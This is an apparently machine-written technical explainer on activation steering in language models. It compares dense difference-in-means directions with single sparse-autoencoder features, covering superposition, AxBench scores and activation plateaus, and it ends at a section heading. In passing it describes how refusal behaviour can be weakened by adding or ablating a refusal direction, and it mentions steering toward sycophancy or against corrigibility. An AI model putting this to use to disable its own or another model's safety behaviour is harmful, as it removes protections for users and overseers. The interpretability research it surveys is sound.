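# Steering language models with one dense direction or one sparse feature, and when entanglement helps

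## How steering with one direction and with one sparse feature works

Activation steering changes a language model's behaviour while it runs, without retraining it or changing the prompt. As the model processes text, it turns each token (a word or a piece of a word) into a long list of numbers, called the token's activations. Anyone with access to the activations can add a fixed vector to them, and a suitable vector can, for example, make the answers more flattering or turn them into refusals. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) breaks the procedure into three steps: picking a concept, computing a vector that captures it, and adding that vector at chosen layers during generation. Most of the disagreement is about how to compute the vector.

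A dense direction comes from averaging whole activations over contrasting examples, and it can affect any number of the model's internal features. A sparse feature comes from a second network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which breaks activations into a few recognisable parts. Steering with a sparse feature means adding the direction of one of those parts. On one view, dense directions steer better *because* they are entangled, so any direction that decomposes cleanly steers weakly. Testing this view requires defining its terms first, because "entangled" has at least three meanings and "steers better" has two.

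### The residual stream and the edit

A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, is a stack of layers, and each token carries one vector up through the stack. This vector is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as simply the sum of the token's original embedding and the output of every earlier layer. A layer takes its input from the stream through a linear projection, computes something, and adds the result back. With $h^{(l)}$ for the vector at the start of layer $l$:

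$$\tilde h^{(l)} = h^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}(h^{(l)}), \qquad h^{(l+1)} = \tilde h^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}(\tilde h^{(l)})$$

The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens (the formula leaves them out for brevity), and the MLP part works on each token separately. Because everything is addition, whatever one layer writes into the stream stays there unless a later layer writes its negative. This is why such a crude edit can work at all: a vector added at layer 13 reaches every layer after it, mixed in with everything else they take as input. The edit is

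$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

where $v$ is the steering vector and $\alpha$ the steering coefficient.

Comparing coefficients alone across papers is almost useless, because the added vector has length $\alpha\|v\|$ and papers scale $v$ differently. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, add their vector at its original length, with no coefficient, while *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) first divides the vector by its length and then multiplies by $\alpha$. If the raw vector has length 20, a coefficient of 1 in the first convention equals a coefficient of 20 in the second. Papers also differ in which tokens they edit, with some adding the vector at every position, some only after the user's prompt, and some only at the last token.

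### A direction from contrasting examples

The simplest recipe uses two prompts. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) runs the model on one prompt that has the wanted property and one that has its opposite (such as "Love" and "Hate"), subtracts the second prompt's activations from the first's, and multiplies the difference by a coefficient. It tunes the coefficient and the layer by trial and error, and middle layers worked best. The weakness of this method is that two prompts differ in many ways besides the intended one, and all of those differences end up in the resulting vector.

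Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, deal with this by averaging over many pairs. Contrastive activation addition (CAA) starts from multiple-choice questions with two answers, one of which shows the target behaviour. One of their questions, on corrigibility, asks the model whether it consents to a change that would make it use more slang. Each question yields two texts, identical except that one ends with the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and the other with the letter of the opposite answer. The experimenters run the model on both texts, record the residual stream at the answer letter, subtract, and average over the dataset $\mathcal D$:

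$$v = \frac{1}{|\mathcal D|}\sum_{(p,\,c_+,\,c_-)\in\mathcal D} \big[a_L(p,c_+) - a_L(p,c_-)\big]$$

Here $a_L$ is the activation at layer $L$, $p$ the question, and $c_+$ and $c_-$ the two answer letters. They then add $v$, times a multiplier, at every position after the prompt. On the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat, the average probability of the corrigible answer went from 0.57 without steering to 0.83 with a multiplier of 1, and to 0.45 with a multiplier of −1. But on the same model, adding the sycophancy vector with a multiplier of 1 lowered the probability of the sycophantic answer from 0.63 to 0.60, when it should have raised it.

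Difference-in-means also works without pairs. Arditi and colleagues average the activations over 128 harmful instructions, average them over 128 harmless ones, and subtract:

$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}$$

The vector $r$ points from one average to the other, and its length is the distance between them. The method computes one such vector for each layer and each token position after the instruction, then keeps the one that does best on a small validation set. *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (2023) uses no examples of the opposite behavior. It subtracts the average activation over general text from the average activation over the target text.

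The average of the differences between paired examples equals the difference of the averages, so pairing affects the vector only through the choice of examples. When both halves of a pair contain the same question, the question cancels out. When the harmful prompts come from one collection and the harmless ones from another, any other regular difference between the collections, such as length or phrasing, also goes into the vector. A dense direction can therefore be broad because the behaviour itself involves many features, or because the examples differed in many ways unrelated to it.

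### Superposition and the sparse autoencoder

All of this assumes that models represent features as directions, so that an activation is roughly a weighted sum $h \approx \sum_i x_i w_i$, where $x_i$ is how active feature $i$ is and $w_i$ is its direction. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained a small network to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were active most of the time, the network represented the two most important ones on perpendicular axes and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Storing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition. It causes interference, because one active feature looks like slight activity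 in its neighbours, but this does little harm when features are rarely active together.

Superposition is the basic reason why feature directions overlap. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) puts the threshold exactly: as long as the represented features number no more than the dimensions, their directions can all be orthogonal, and past that point they cannot. How much overlap does the counting force, though? Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give the classical lower bound. Among $d$ unit-length directions in $m$ dimensions, at least one pair has a cosine similarity of at least

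$$\sqrt{\frac{d-m}{m(d-1)}}$$

in absolute value. In Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity*, researchers decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. Putting $d=4000$ and $m=512$ into the formula gives about 0.04, which is tiny. Crowding alone, then, forces only slight overlap when the directions are well spread, and any large overlap between two features needs some further explanation, such as related meanings.

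The sparsity that makes superposition affordable also offers a way to undo it. If only a few features are active on any token, one can look for a dictionary of directions from which a few entries rebuild each activation. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) did this with no labels at all, only recorded activations. In the notation of Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, lightly rearranged, the network has an encoder and a decoder:

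$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder turns the activation $h$ into a much longer list $z$, one entry per dictionary feature. The function $\sigma$ is typically a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder then adds up the dictionary directions, each weighted by its entry in $z$, to produce the reconstruction $\hat h$. Training minimises

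$$\mathcal L = \|h-\hat h\|_2^2 + \beta\|z\|_1$$

where the first term penalises bad reconstruction and the second penalises the sum of the absolute entries of $z$, which pushes most of them to zero. The constant $\beta$ sets the exchange rate. A larger $\beta$ gives fewer active features and a worse copy of $h$.

To steer with a sparse feature, one first finds out what the features mean, usually by reading the texts on which each is most active. One then takes column $j$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$, called $d_j$, and sets $v = d_j$ in the steering equation. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) describes such interventions along decoder directions as one of the two standard ways of interpreting a feature. The decoder column $d_j$ that the feature writes need not point the same way as the encoder row that detects it, so a feature that fires reliably on a concept may still be poor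 at producing it. An SAE also often splits one concept into several near-duplicate features, as Liu and colleagues stress, so steering with a single feature may capture only part of the concept. This is called feature splitting.

### Adding, clamping and removing

Adding $\alpha v$ shifts the activation at every edited token by the same amount, whatever that activation already contains. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) describes this as a main limitation of CAA because the result depends partly on how much of the behaviour was present before steering.

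Clamping sets a feature to a chosen value instead. The early "sentiment neuron" experiment, which Ostermann and colleagues cite as a forerunner of steering, fixed the activation of one unit in this way. For an SAE feature, replacing $z_j$ by a constant $c$ and leaving everything else alone (including whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct) comes to

$$h' = h + (c - z_j)\,d_j$$

Clamping is addition with a coefficient that depends on the token. Suppose a feature's activation is 0 on one token and 6 on another. Adding 10 would raise these to 10 and 16, while clamping to 10 sets both to 10 by adding 10 on the first token and 4 on the second.

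Removing a direction subtracts the activation's component along it: $h' = h - \hat r\hat r^{\top}h$, where $\hat r$ is the unit-length direction. This requires no choice of coefficient. Arditi and colleagues remove the direction at every layer and position so that it can't reappear, but they add their vector at only one layer.

Removing a direction and clamping a feature to zero have the same effect only if features don't overlap. Take two features with unit directions $d_1=(1,0)$ and $d_2=(0.6,\,0.8)$, whose cosine similarity is 0.6, and let the first be active at 2 and the second at 5. The activation is $2d_1+5d_2=(5,4)$. Clamping feature 1 to zero subtracts $2d_1$ and leaves $(3,4)$, which is $5d_2$. Removing the direction $d_1$ leaves $(0,4)$, because it also removes the part of $5d_2$ that lies along $d_1$. If we test a direction by removing it, we may therefore attribute to it effects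 that come from overlapping features.

### Three things called entanglement

A steering vector has breadth when it has components on many features. For example, if four features have perpendicular directions, the vector $(1,0,0,0)$ has no breadth, and $(0.5,\,0.5,\,0.5,\,0.5)$ has as much as four features allow. Both vectors have length 1, but the second moves each feature only half as far as the first moves its one feature.

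Overlap is a property of the feature directions, whatever vector one steers with. With $d_1$ and $d_2$ as above, adding $5d_1$ also raises the activation's projection on $d_2$ by 3, although the vector consists of one feature and nothing else. Whether the rest of the network reacts to those 3 units is a separate matter. Shi and colleagues work through three unit directions in a plane at 120° to one another, each pair with inner product −½. Activating one feature lowers the readings of the other two by half as much, but a ReLU deletes negative readings, so no trace of the overlap survives. (When all three are equally active they sum to zero, and no decoder can tell that from silence.)

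Cross-talk is a property of behaviour. Suppose a vector meant to stop a model from answering dangerous requests raises refusals of those requests from 60% to 95%, and refusals of harmless requests from 2% to 30%. The 28 points on harmless requests are cross-talk. Ostermann and colleagues call its absence "specificity". Panickssery and colleagues looked for it by giving steered models ten questions from each of the 57 subjects of MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and found no significant effect. (Shi and colleagues use the word "cross-talk" for interference when reading a feature out, which is a consequence of overlap and not a change in behaviour.)

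A real case can involve more than one of these. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed separate directions for eleven kinds of refusal and found them geometrically distinct. An SAE analysis explained the directions as a shared core of refusal features plus features specific to each category, which is breadth. Yet steering along the different directions produced much the same trade-off between refusing when the model should and refusing too much, which is cross-talk.

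Breadth, overlap and cross-talk do not imply one another. A broad vector has no cross-talk if all its features serve the target behaviour, and a single feature with no overlap can still cause a lot of cross-talk if later layers use it for two jobs. Yet arguments about steering often treat a claim about one as if it established a claim about another. For example, it does not follow from models storing features in superposition (overlap) that a good steering vector must combine many features (breadth). Nor does it follow from SAE features being disentangled that steering with them has no side effects (cross-talk). *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) describes a similar confusion over the older term "distributed". People applied it both to representations in which several independent features combine to describe one object and to those in which many features share too few neurons, though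 these are competing strategies with different properties.

### Measuring decomposability and steerability

In the toy-model paper, Elhage and colleagues use "decomposability" for a yes-or-no property, meaning that activations can be described through features one can understand independently. Comparing steering vectors requires a measure of how few sparse features account for a vector, and how accurately. A natural measure is the number of features needed to cover 50% or 90% of the vector's squared length. For example, a vector with components 0.8, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 on five perpendicular features has squared components 0.64, 0.25, 0.09, 0.01 and 0.01, which add up to 1. The largest component alone covers more than 50%, but covering 90% takes three features because the first two reach only 89%.

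When features overlap, the squared coefficients no longer sum to the vector's squared length. For example, $d_1+d_2$ from the earlier example has squared length 3.2, not 2. It is safer to rebuild the vector from its best $k$ features as $\hat v_k$ and report the share recovered, $1-\|v-\hat v_k\|^2/\|v\|^2$. Variance explained is the analogous figure for the whole SAE, the share of the variation in activations that its reconstructions capture. It matters because a count of features doesn't measure what the SAE missed. The count also depends on the dictionary. If the SAE has split one concept into five near-duplicate features, a vector for that concept will seem to involve five features, though it would involve only one in a more sensible dictionary.

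A ReLU encoder cannot return negative entries, but a difference-of-means steering vector generally points away from some features as well as towards others. Encoding the vector directly therefore loses the part that points away from features. One alternative is to encode the positive and negative examples separately, then subtract the average $z$ of the negative examples from that of the positive examples.

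Steerability is how much the target behaviour changes for a given size of push while the text stays coherent. On multiple-choice questions, researchers can measure it from the probability of the matching answer. For free text, they usually ask another model to judge. Panickssery and colleagues had GPT-4 rate how much of the behaviour each answer showed, from 1 to 10, and the AxBench benchmark also relies on ratings from a judge model. A concept score alone can be misleading, because a model that only repeats one flattering sentence can score high on sycophancy. Researchers therefore also need a fluency score, from a judge or from statistics on short runs of words. Panickssery and colleagues found that large multipliers degraded the text, so they restricted the range they used. Steerability also varies a good deal between prompts, which averages don't show. *Understanding Unreliability of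 Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) traces this variation partly to the geometry of the training activations.

Another measure is the smallest push $\alpha\|v\|$ that raises the concept score above some threshold. It can rank vectors differently from the peak score. Suppose vector A reaches a score of 6 with a push of 4 and peaks at 7 before the text becomes incoherent, while vector B needs a push of 6 to reach the same score but can reach 9. A is more efficient, but B can produce a stronger effect, so "steers better" is ambiguous unless the measure is specified.

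### The conjecture

The view examined here is that, for a given model, behaviour and layer, steering vectors that take more sparse features to describe change the behaviour more when the steering strength and the fluency of the text are held equal. This claim can be tested, but no known paper establishes it as a general law, so it remains a conjecture.

Steering with many features at once can have a larger effect than steering with one. If a vector of length 1 is spread evenly over $k$ perpendicular features, it moves each of them by $1/\sqrt{k}$. If the behaviour responds equally to all $k$ features and their effects simply add, the total effect is $k\times 1/\sqrt{k}=\sqrt{k}$, so a hundred features give ten times the effect of one. But if only one of the hundred affects the behaviour, the effect is a tenth of what steering with that feature alone would give. Whether spreading the vector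 helps therefore depends on how many of its features affect the behaviour. Breadth alone can't explain the benefit, because a random vector has components on nearly every feature and would then steer every behaviour well.

The main rival explanation is that dense directions may steer better because labelled examples select the right features, and that their breadth is incidental. A dense direction comes from labelled examples of the desired behaviour, whereas an SAE learns its dictionary without being trained for any particular behaviour, and someone then has to pick an entry.

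Several results would count against the conjecture. A dense vector might keep its effect when cut down to its few largest features and scaled back to its original length, or a single well-chosen feature might match the dense vector when both are applied at the same strength. Steering might work best in the layers where the vectors decompose most cleanly, or features that are easy to tell apart might be just as easy to steer as those that blur together. The advantage of dense vectors might also disappear whenever the comparison holds fluency and side effects fixed, leaving no advantage for entanglement to explain. Showing that the dense vector steers better is not enough to support the conjecture. Removing its small components should also weaken the steering, and by more than removing equally small components from a vector unrelated to the behaviour.

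## The case that moving many features at once steers more strongly

The argument for moving many features at once is that the behaviour people want to steer may involve several of them. A formal answer differs from a chatty one in its vocabulary, contractions, punctuation and opening. If a model has a separate feature for each of these, no single feature represents formality, and pushing hard on the one for contractions removes them but leaves the answer otherwise as chatty as before. Refusal may work similarly. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* found that eleven kinds of refusal shared a core of several features, and that each kind also had features of its own.

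The way later layers take in these features matters too. Each neuron in the next MLP has a vector of input weights $u$, and its input is the inner product of $u$ with the residual stream. Writing the stream as a weighted sum of feature directions $d_i$ gives

$$u\cdot h \approx \sum_i x_i\,(u\cdot d_i)$$

so the neuron adds up contributions from every feature whose direction lies partly along $u$. (Models also rescale the stream before each layer, which changes the size of the total but not the adding.) Suppose ten perpendicular features contribute 0.3 each when active at 1, and the neuron switches on above 2. Together they supply 3, which is enough. One feature on its own would have to rise to nearly 7, probably far outside its range on ordinary text, and the output may turn to nonsense before the behaviour appears. A vector spread over all ten only has to lift each of them to 0.67, and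 its total length is then 2.1 instead of 6.7.

Real steering vectors contain many features. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) breaks down five vectors, for traits such as autonomy and deference, over an SAE with 16,384 features. Covering half of a vector's squared length took between 48 features (for autonomy) and 113 (for tool use), and covering 90% took between 228 and 462. The paper calls the vectors extremely sparse because 113 features are less than 1% of the dictionary, but even 48 is many more than one. The paper also suggests that the autonomy vector may have worked well because it was the most concentrated of the five, which is the opposite of the conjecture, though one trait out of five is weak evidence either way.

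A feature can also be present in a vector without contributing to its steering effect. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) comes closer to showing that the parts matter. It split difference-in-means vectors into constituents, using two models and two depths, and found that the constituents had distinguishable steering effects. A vector for unsafe behaviour contained directions for rejecting requests, and removing them changed the model's behaviour in a targeted way. *SAE features for refusal and sycophancy steering vectors* decomposed a refusal vector for Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, found several abstract refusal features in it, and steered with linear combinations of them. So several parts of a dense vector can affect behaviour. The argument for breadth also requires the whole vector to steer more strongly than its best part at the same length. And if the parts have different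 effects, some may well cause unwanted behaviour.

### The nearest thing to an outright statement

No known paper states the conjecture outright. It combines claims that different authors make separately.

Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, come closest to making this case, although their claim is about overlap between features, not breadth. They steered with one SAE feature at a time and recorded the smallest coefficient that raised a model's refusal rate by ten percentage points. Features in crowded parts of the dictionary, where many other decoder directions point roughly the same way, needed smaller coefficients. In the clearest case, layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, the rank correlation between crowding and the required coefficient was −0.546. The correlations were much weaker in Llama-3.1-8B. Their explanation is that pushing along one feature also pushes along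 its neighbours. This lowers the required coefficient only when the neighbours promote the same behaviour. The neighbours of easily steered features did have an average cosine similarity of 0.129 with a general refusal direction, against 0.038 for the neighbours of features that were hard to steer. But that refusal direction was the average of the features under study, so a feature surrounded by other refusal features was likely to score high on this measure anyway.

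Other authors treat entanglement as a cost. *Right Token, Right Time* (2026) builds its steering direction from a few SAE features in the expectation that this direction will be less entangled with unrelated attributes than a difference-in-means vector. For some behaviours, one feature is enough. In *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026) could add or remove negation in translations with a single SAE feature, scaled to push as strongly as the dense vector. This is not very surprising, since negation is a much narrower property than tone, but it means the argument from joint reading can't cover every behaviour.

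### The linear case in numbers

How many of a vector's features have to be relevant before breadth pays? The earlier calculation covered only the extremes, with either all of them relevant or just one. Take the same equal mix of $n$ perpendicular features, scaled to length 1 and added with coefficient $\alpha$, and suppose that $m$ of them each change the behaviour by $w$ per unit of movement while the others do nothing. If the effects add up, then

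$$\text{effect of the mix} = \alpha w\,\frac{m}{\sqrt n}, \qquad \text{effect of one relevant feature} = \alpha w$$

and the mix wins whenever $m$ is greater than $\sqrt n$. For $n=25$:

| Relevant features out of 25 | Effect compared with one relevant feature |
|---|---|
| 25 | 5 times |
| 10 | 2 times |
| 5 | the same |
| 4 | 0.8 times |

To match a single feature, a vector needs a smaller share of relevant features as it includes more features: 20% for 25 features, 10% for 100 and 1% for 10,000. This strengthens the case for dense directions considerably, since a vector can beat a single feature even if most of its features are irrelevant. The 228 features that cover 90% of the autonomy vector have unequal weights, but if the weights were equal, only about 15 of those features would need to be relevant to match a single feature.

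The irrelevant features still weaken the steering. In the case with 5 relevant features, dropping the other 20 and rescaling the vector to length 1 raises the effect from 1 times that of a single feature to $\sqrt5$, or about 2.2, times. This fits an observation on GPT-2 XL, recounted in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (2024), that removing seemingly irrelevant features sometimes improved steering.

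Results from Liu and colleagues roughly match this expectation. They ranked SAE features by how strongly each was associated with the target behaviour, then steered Gemma-2-2B with the top 100, the top 200 and so on up to 1,500. For most methods, the success rate rose quickly, then levelled off, and in some cases it fell. They conclude that lower-ranked features contribute little or work against the target. However, their steering vector is a weighted sum of features, so adding features can also make it longer, which may explain part of the early rise.

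Real vectors don't weight their features equally. With components $a_i$ whose squares add up to 1, and effects $w_i$, the total is

$$\alpha\sum_i a_i w_i = \alpha\,\|w\|\cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the list of components and the list of effects. The best single feature gives $\alpha w_{\max}$ (taking all effects to be positive), so the dense vector wins when $\cos\theta$ exceeds $w_{\max}/\|w\|$. If 25 features matter equally, a cosine of 0.2 is enough. If one feature accounts for nearly all of the effect, the dense vector has to point almost exactly along that feature just to keep up.

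So pushing in the right direction should matter more than moving many features, and some indirect evidence supports this. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) examines measures of how well the activations of positive and negative examples separate, some of which predict how steerable a behaviour is. It then uses synthetic data with a known true direction to test whether these measures track how closely the steering vector matches that direction, how many features are active at once, or how much the feature directions overlap. The measures that best predicted steerability in real models tracked the match with the true direction. That match can only be observed in the synthetic data, so the link to real models is an inference.

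Overlap changes the sums. Let all $n$ features be relevant, let every pair have cosine similarity $c$, and keep $w$ as the effect of moving one unit along any one of them. The sum of the directions then has squared length $n + n(n-1)c$, and scaling it back to length 1 leaves a gain over a single feature of

$$\frac{\sqrt n}{\sqrt{1+(n-1)c}}$$

With 25 features and $c=0.04$, about the overlap that crowding alone produced in the earlier 4,000-feature example, the gain is 3.6 instead of 5. With $c=0.25$ it is 1.89, and adding more features cannot raise it above 2. A value like 0.25 is plausible for features that cluster around one behaviour. In Khan and colleagues' strongest case, the average cosine between a refusal-related feature and its 50 nearest neighbours was 0.21.

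But keeping $w$ fixed hides an effect of overlap on the single feature. Suppose later layers measure the activation's projection on each of the 25 directions and give each projection the same weight $r$. With no overlap, a unit push along one feature has an effect of $r$, and a unit push along the mix has an effect of $5r$. With $c=0.25$, the push along one feature also raises the other 24 projections by 0.25 each, so its effect is $7r$, while the mix reaches $13.2r$. The single feature has gained proportionally more, and the ratio between them is again 1.89. This is the neighbour effect that Khan and colleagues propose, so their result doesn't support dense steering over sparse steering. "Entanglement helps" can be true if it means that overlap among relevant features makes a sparse feature steer better, but the same overlap weakens the case for moving many features at once because it reduces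 the dense direction's relative advantage.

Combining features causes a further problem when they overlap with features outside the combination. *Structural Instability of Feature Composition* (2026) tested this in Qwen-VL, a model that handles images and text, using about 500 verified features for attributes such as "red" or "cylinder". It added several of these features together and measured how much of the sum fell on all the other dictionary directions. Combinations of these real, related features broke down slightly earlier than the random baseline.

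### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora et al., 2025) compared dense directions, SAE features, prompting and finetuning on the same 500 concepts, which came from published descriptions of SAE features. It used the instruction-tuned versions of Google's Gemma-2-2B, steered at layers 10 and 20, and Gemma-2-9B, steered at layers 20 and 31. Each concept had 144 training examples. GPT-4o-mini wrote the half that expressed the concept, and the model to be steered wrote the other half without being told to include it.

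Difference-in-means works here as described earlier. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, also produces one dense direction, but learns it by training. The direction is trained both to detect the concept and, when added to the activations, to make the model more likely to produce the responses that express it. The SAE method adds the decoder direction of the feature whose description supplied the concept.

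To score a method, they generated responses of up to 128 tokens to ten everyday instructions per concept, at 14 steering strengths. A language-model judge gave each response separate ratings of 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and any zero makes the overall score zero. They used half of the instructions to pick the best strength for each method and concept, and the other half to calculate the final score.

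| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | Average | Wins against SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 0.894 | 94.5% |
| LoReFT (finetuned edits to activations) | 0.701 | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.764 | 0.741 | 89.0% |
| Full finetuning (20 concepts only) | 0.637 | 0.714 | – | – | 0.676 | 88.8% |
| LoRA (finetuned additions to weights) | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 | 0.615 | 82.5% |
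| ReFT-r1 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 | 0.543 | 81.8% |
| Difference-in-means | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 | 0.239 | 58.7% |
| SAE feature, chosen by description | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 | 0.165 | – |
| SAE feature, chosen with labels | 0.166 | 0.132 | 0.186 | 0.143 | 0.157 | 48.8% |
| Linear probe | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.108 | 0.099 | 0.098 | 43.0% |

The last column gives the share of concepts on which a method beat the SAE feature chosen by description, with ties counting as half a win. Difference-in-means did better than the SAE features, but neither did well. The smallest score above zero is 1, so difference-in-means' average of 0.239 means that at most 24% of its responses scored above zero on all three ratings, compared with at most 17% for the SAE features.

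The gap between 0.239 and 0.165 may not be due to entanglement alone, because the two methods differ in more than how many features they move. Difference-in-means used labelled examples, while the SAE method relied on an automatic description to match a feature to a concept. Wu and colleagues attribute part of the weak SAE result to these descriptions, which are often about particular words and miss more abstract ideas. They also had to use SAEs trained on the base version of the smaller model, but this can't explain much of the gap, because it is about as wide on the larger model.

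The other dense directions are a bigger problem for the entanglement explanation. A linear probe is a direction trained to tell the two kinds of examples apart. It can affect any number of features and uses the same labelled examples as difference-in-means, yet it scored below the SAE feature. So did directions based on the main axis of variation in the activations (0.105) or in the differences between pairs of examples (0.127), and a vector trained only to make the concept responses more likely (0.026). Of the six dense directions in the benchmark, only difference-in-means and ReFT-r1 beat the SAE feature. ReFT-r1 scored more than twice as high as difference-in-means, although nothing in its training favours broader directions. How a direction is found evidently matters a great deal, however much breadth also contributes.

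Wu and colleagues also used the labelled examples to pick the SAE feature that best separated texts with the concept from texts without it, but the score dropped slightly. However, a feature that detects a concept well may not be good at producing it, and both *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) and later work that Shi and colleagues review got better results from SAEs by choosing features differently.

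AxBench is a limited test of the argument from joint reading for two reasons. Many of its concepts are close to single words, for which one feature should come closest to being enough, so the benchmark may understate how much moving many features helps with tone or refusal. It also ran each method at its best strength for each concept. The scores therefore compare the best steering each method can achieve, and needing a large push lowers a method's score only if the push makes the text worse.

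### Activation plateaus

Actual models often don't respond in proportion to the size of a push. A small change to the activations at an early layer may have almost no effect on later layers until it passes a certain size. Researchers call the range where the effect stays small an activation plateau. It may result from error correction, since a model can only compute reliably if it dampens the interference that superposition causes. A push in a random direction resembles slight interference on many features, so the model would dampen it too.

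A preliminary study posted on a forum used plateaus to compare dense, sparse and random directions. The experimenters computed difference-in-means vectors from thirty matched prompts per class, for English versus Mandarin, Python versus Haskell, and male versus female. On held-out prompts, they rotated the last token's activation towards each direction, keeping its length constant, at layer 2 of Gemma 2-9B and Llama 3.1-8B and layer 7 of Qwen 3-1.7B. They then measured the distance between the original and altered activations at the second-to-last layer. The random directions were differences between activations on randomly chosen web texts, which are a tougher baseline than pure noise because these differences follow the directions in which activations vary most.

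In every combination they tried, the contrastive vector left the plateau at a much smaller angle than the other directions, while SAE features mostly behaved like random directions. The same pattern appeared when they added vectors without fixing the length, measured the change in output probabilities, or edited layer 8 instead of layer 2. For English to Mandarin in Qwen 3, the share of Mandarin tokens in the output peaked at around 80%, at an angle of about 20 degrees, which changes the activation by roughly a third of its length.

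Unlike AxBench, this study compares directions at equal strength, and the dense ones clearly do better. It is less clear that breadth is the reason. In the example of 25 relevant, perpendicular features, suppose that movement below 1 has no effect. If this threshold applies to each feature separately, a single feature leaves the plateau at a push of 1, while the equal mix needs a push of 5 because each feature gets only a fifth of it. Breadth would then delay the response. If later layers add the features up before applying the threshold, the mix leaves the plateau at 0.2 and the single feature still at 1. The contrastive vectors leave the plateau early, which fits this second arrangement. It is the argument from joint reading with a threshold added.

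The evidence fits another account equally well, and the experimenters prefer that account. They regard the contrastive vectors as their best guess at some of the model's true features, and the SAE directions as having no special role in the model. If they are right, a contrastive vector steers strongly because it lies close to a single direction that the model uses, and it looks broad only because the SAE has no entry for that direction and must represent it as a combination of many others.

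The choice of SAE features also leaves some doubt about the comparison. The main test used features that were already strongly active on the prompt, and there is no particular reason to expect that pushing further along an English feature would turn English into Mandarin. The experimenters also tried features that were active on the opposite class, such as Mandarin features on English prompts, and got similar results. But they did not search for the SAE feature with the largest effect on the output language, whereas the contrastive vector came from examples that differed in language.

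## The case that one well-chosen sparse feature is enough

SAE features may have done badly in these comparisons because the experimenters picked the wrong ones. Both AxBench and the plateau study chose features mainly by what activates them, without first checking how amplifying a feature changes the output. If many features detect a concept but can't produce it, the average performance of the chosen features is a poor measure of how well the best one steers.

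### Input scores and output scores

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* measures detecting and producing separately, with an input score and an output score for each feature. Both start from a list of tokens that the feature ought to promote. To get the list, the method takes the feature's decoder column $d_i$ and treats it as if it were the model's final activation:

$$s_i = W_U^{\top}\,\mathrm{LN}(d_i)$$

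Here LN is the model's last normalisation step, and $W_U$ is the matrix that turns the final activation into a score for each token in the vocabulary. The 20 highest-scoring tokens form the list $\ell_i$. Researchers call this shortcut the logit lens.

For the input score, the method collects between 20 and 100 sentences that activate the feature strongly and notes the token in each where the feature peaks. If $T$ is the set of those tokens, the score is the share of them that are also on the list:

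$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{|\{t\in T : t\in \ell_i\}|}{|T|}$$

The output score requires an intervention. The model reads a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", while the experimenters raise the feature by ten times the activation of whichever feature is most active there. They then find the token from $\ell_i$ that ranks highest among the model's predictions for the next token. With $r$ for its rank, $p$ for its probability and $|V|$ for the size of the vocabulary,

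$$P = \Big(1-\frac{r}{|V|}\Big)\,p, \qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{unsteered}}$$

On a neutral prompt, $P_{\text{unsteered}}$ is close to zero, so one run of the model per feature is enough. The rank hardly affects the score because, in a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, even a token ranked 1,000th loses only 0.4% of its score. The output score is therefore roughly the probability of the highest-ranked token on the list.

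Two of the paper's examples show the difference. A feature in layer 8 fires on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 but an output score of almost zero. Turning it up far enough makes the model write "school school school", as if it had just read "primary". A feature for hair in layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. At the right strength, it produces a coherent sentence about a girl whose hair is a mess, but turning it up too far also ends in repetition ("hair hair hair"). Among 2,600 features sampled from Gemma-2-2B and 4,200 from Gemma-2-9B, few scored high on both. Those few can be awkward to steer with. For example, turning up a feature whose top token is "contact" made the model write "lenses" repeatedly.

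To test whether the output score predicts steering, the experimenters continued 50 neutral openings with each feature turned up and counted how many tokens from $\ell_i$ appeared. Without filtering, the average was 0.5 to 0.6 per text. Dropping the roughly 60% of features with an output score below 0.01 raised the average by around 0.4, and a threshold of 0.9 brought it to between 1.1 and 1.4. Dropping features at random made no real difference. But this test counts the same 20 tokens that define the output score, so it mostly confirms that a feature that promotes its words once will keep promoting them. AxBench is a more independent test because it uses a judge model.

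### How large the gain on AxBench is

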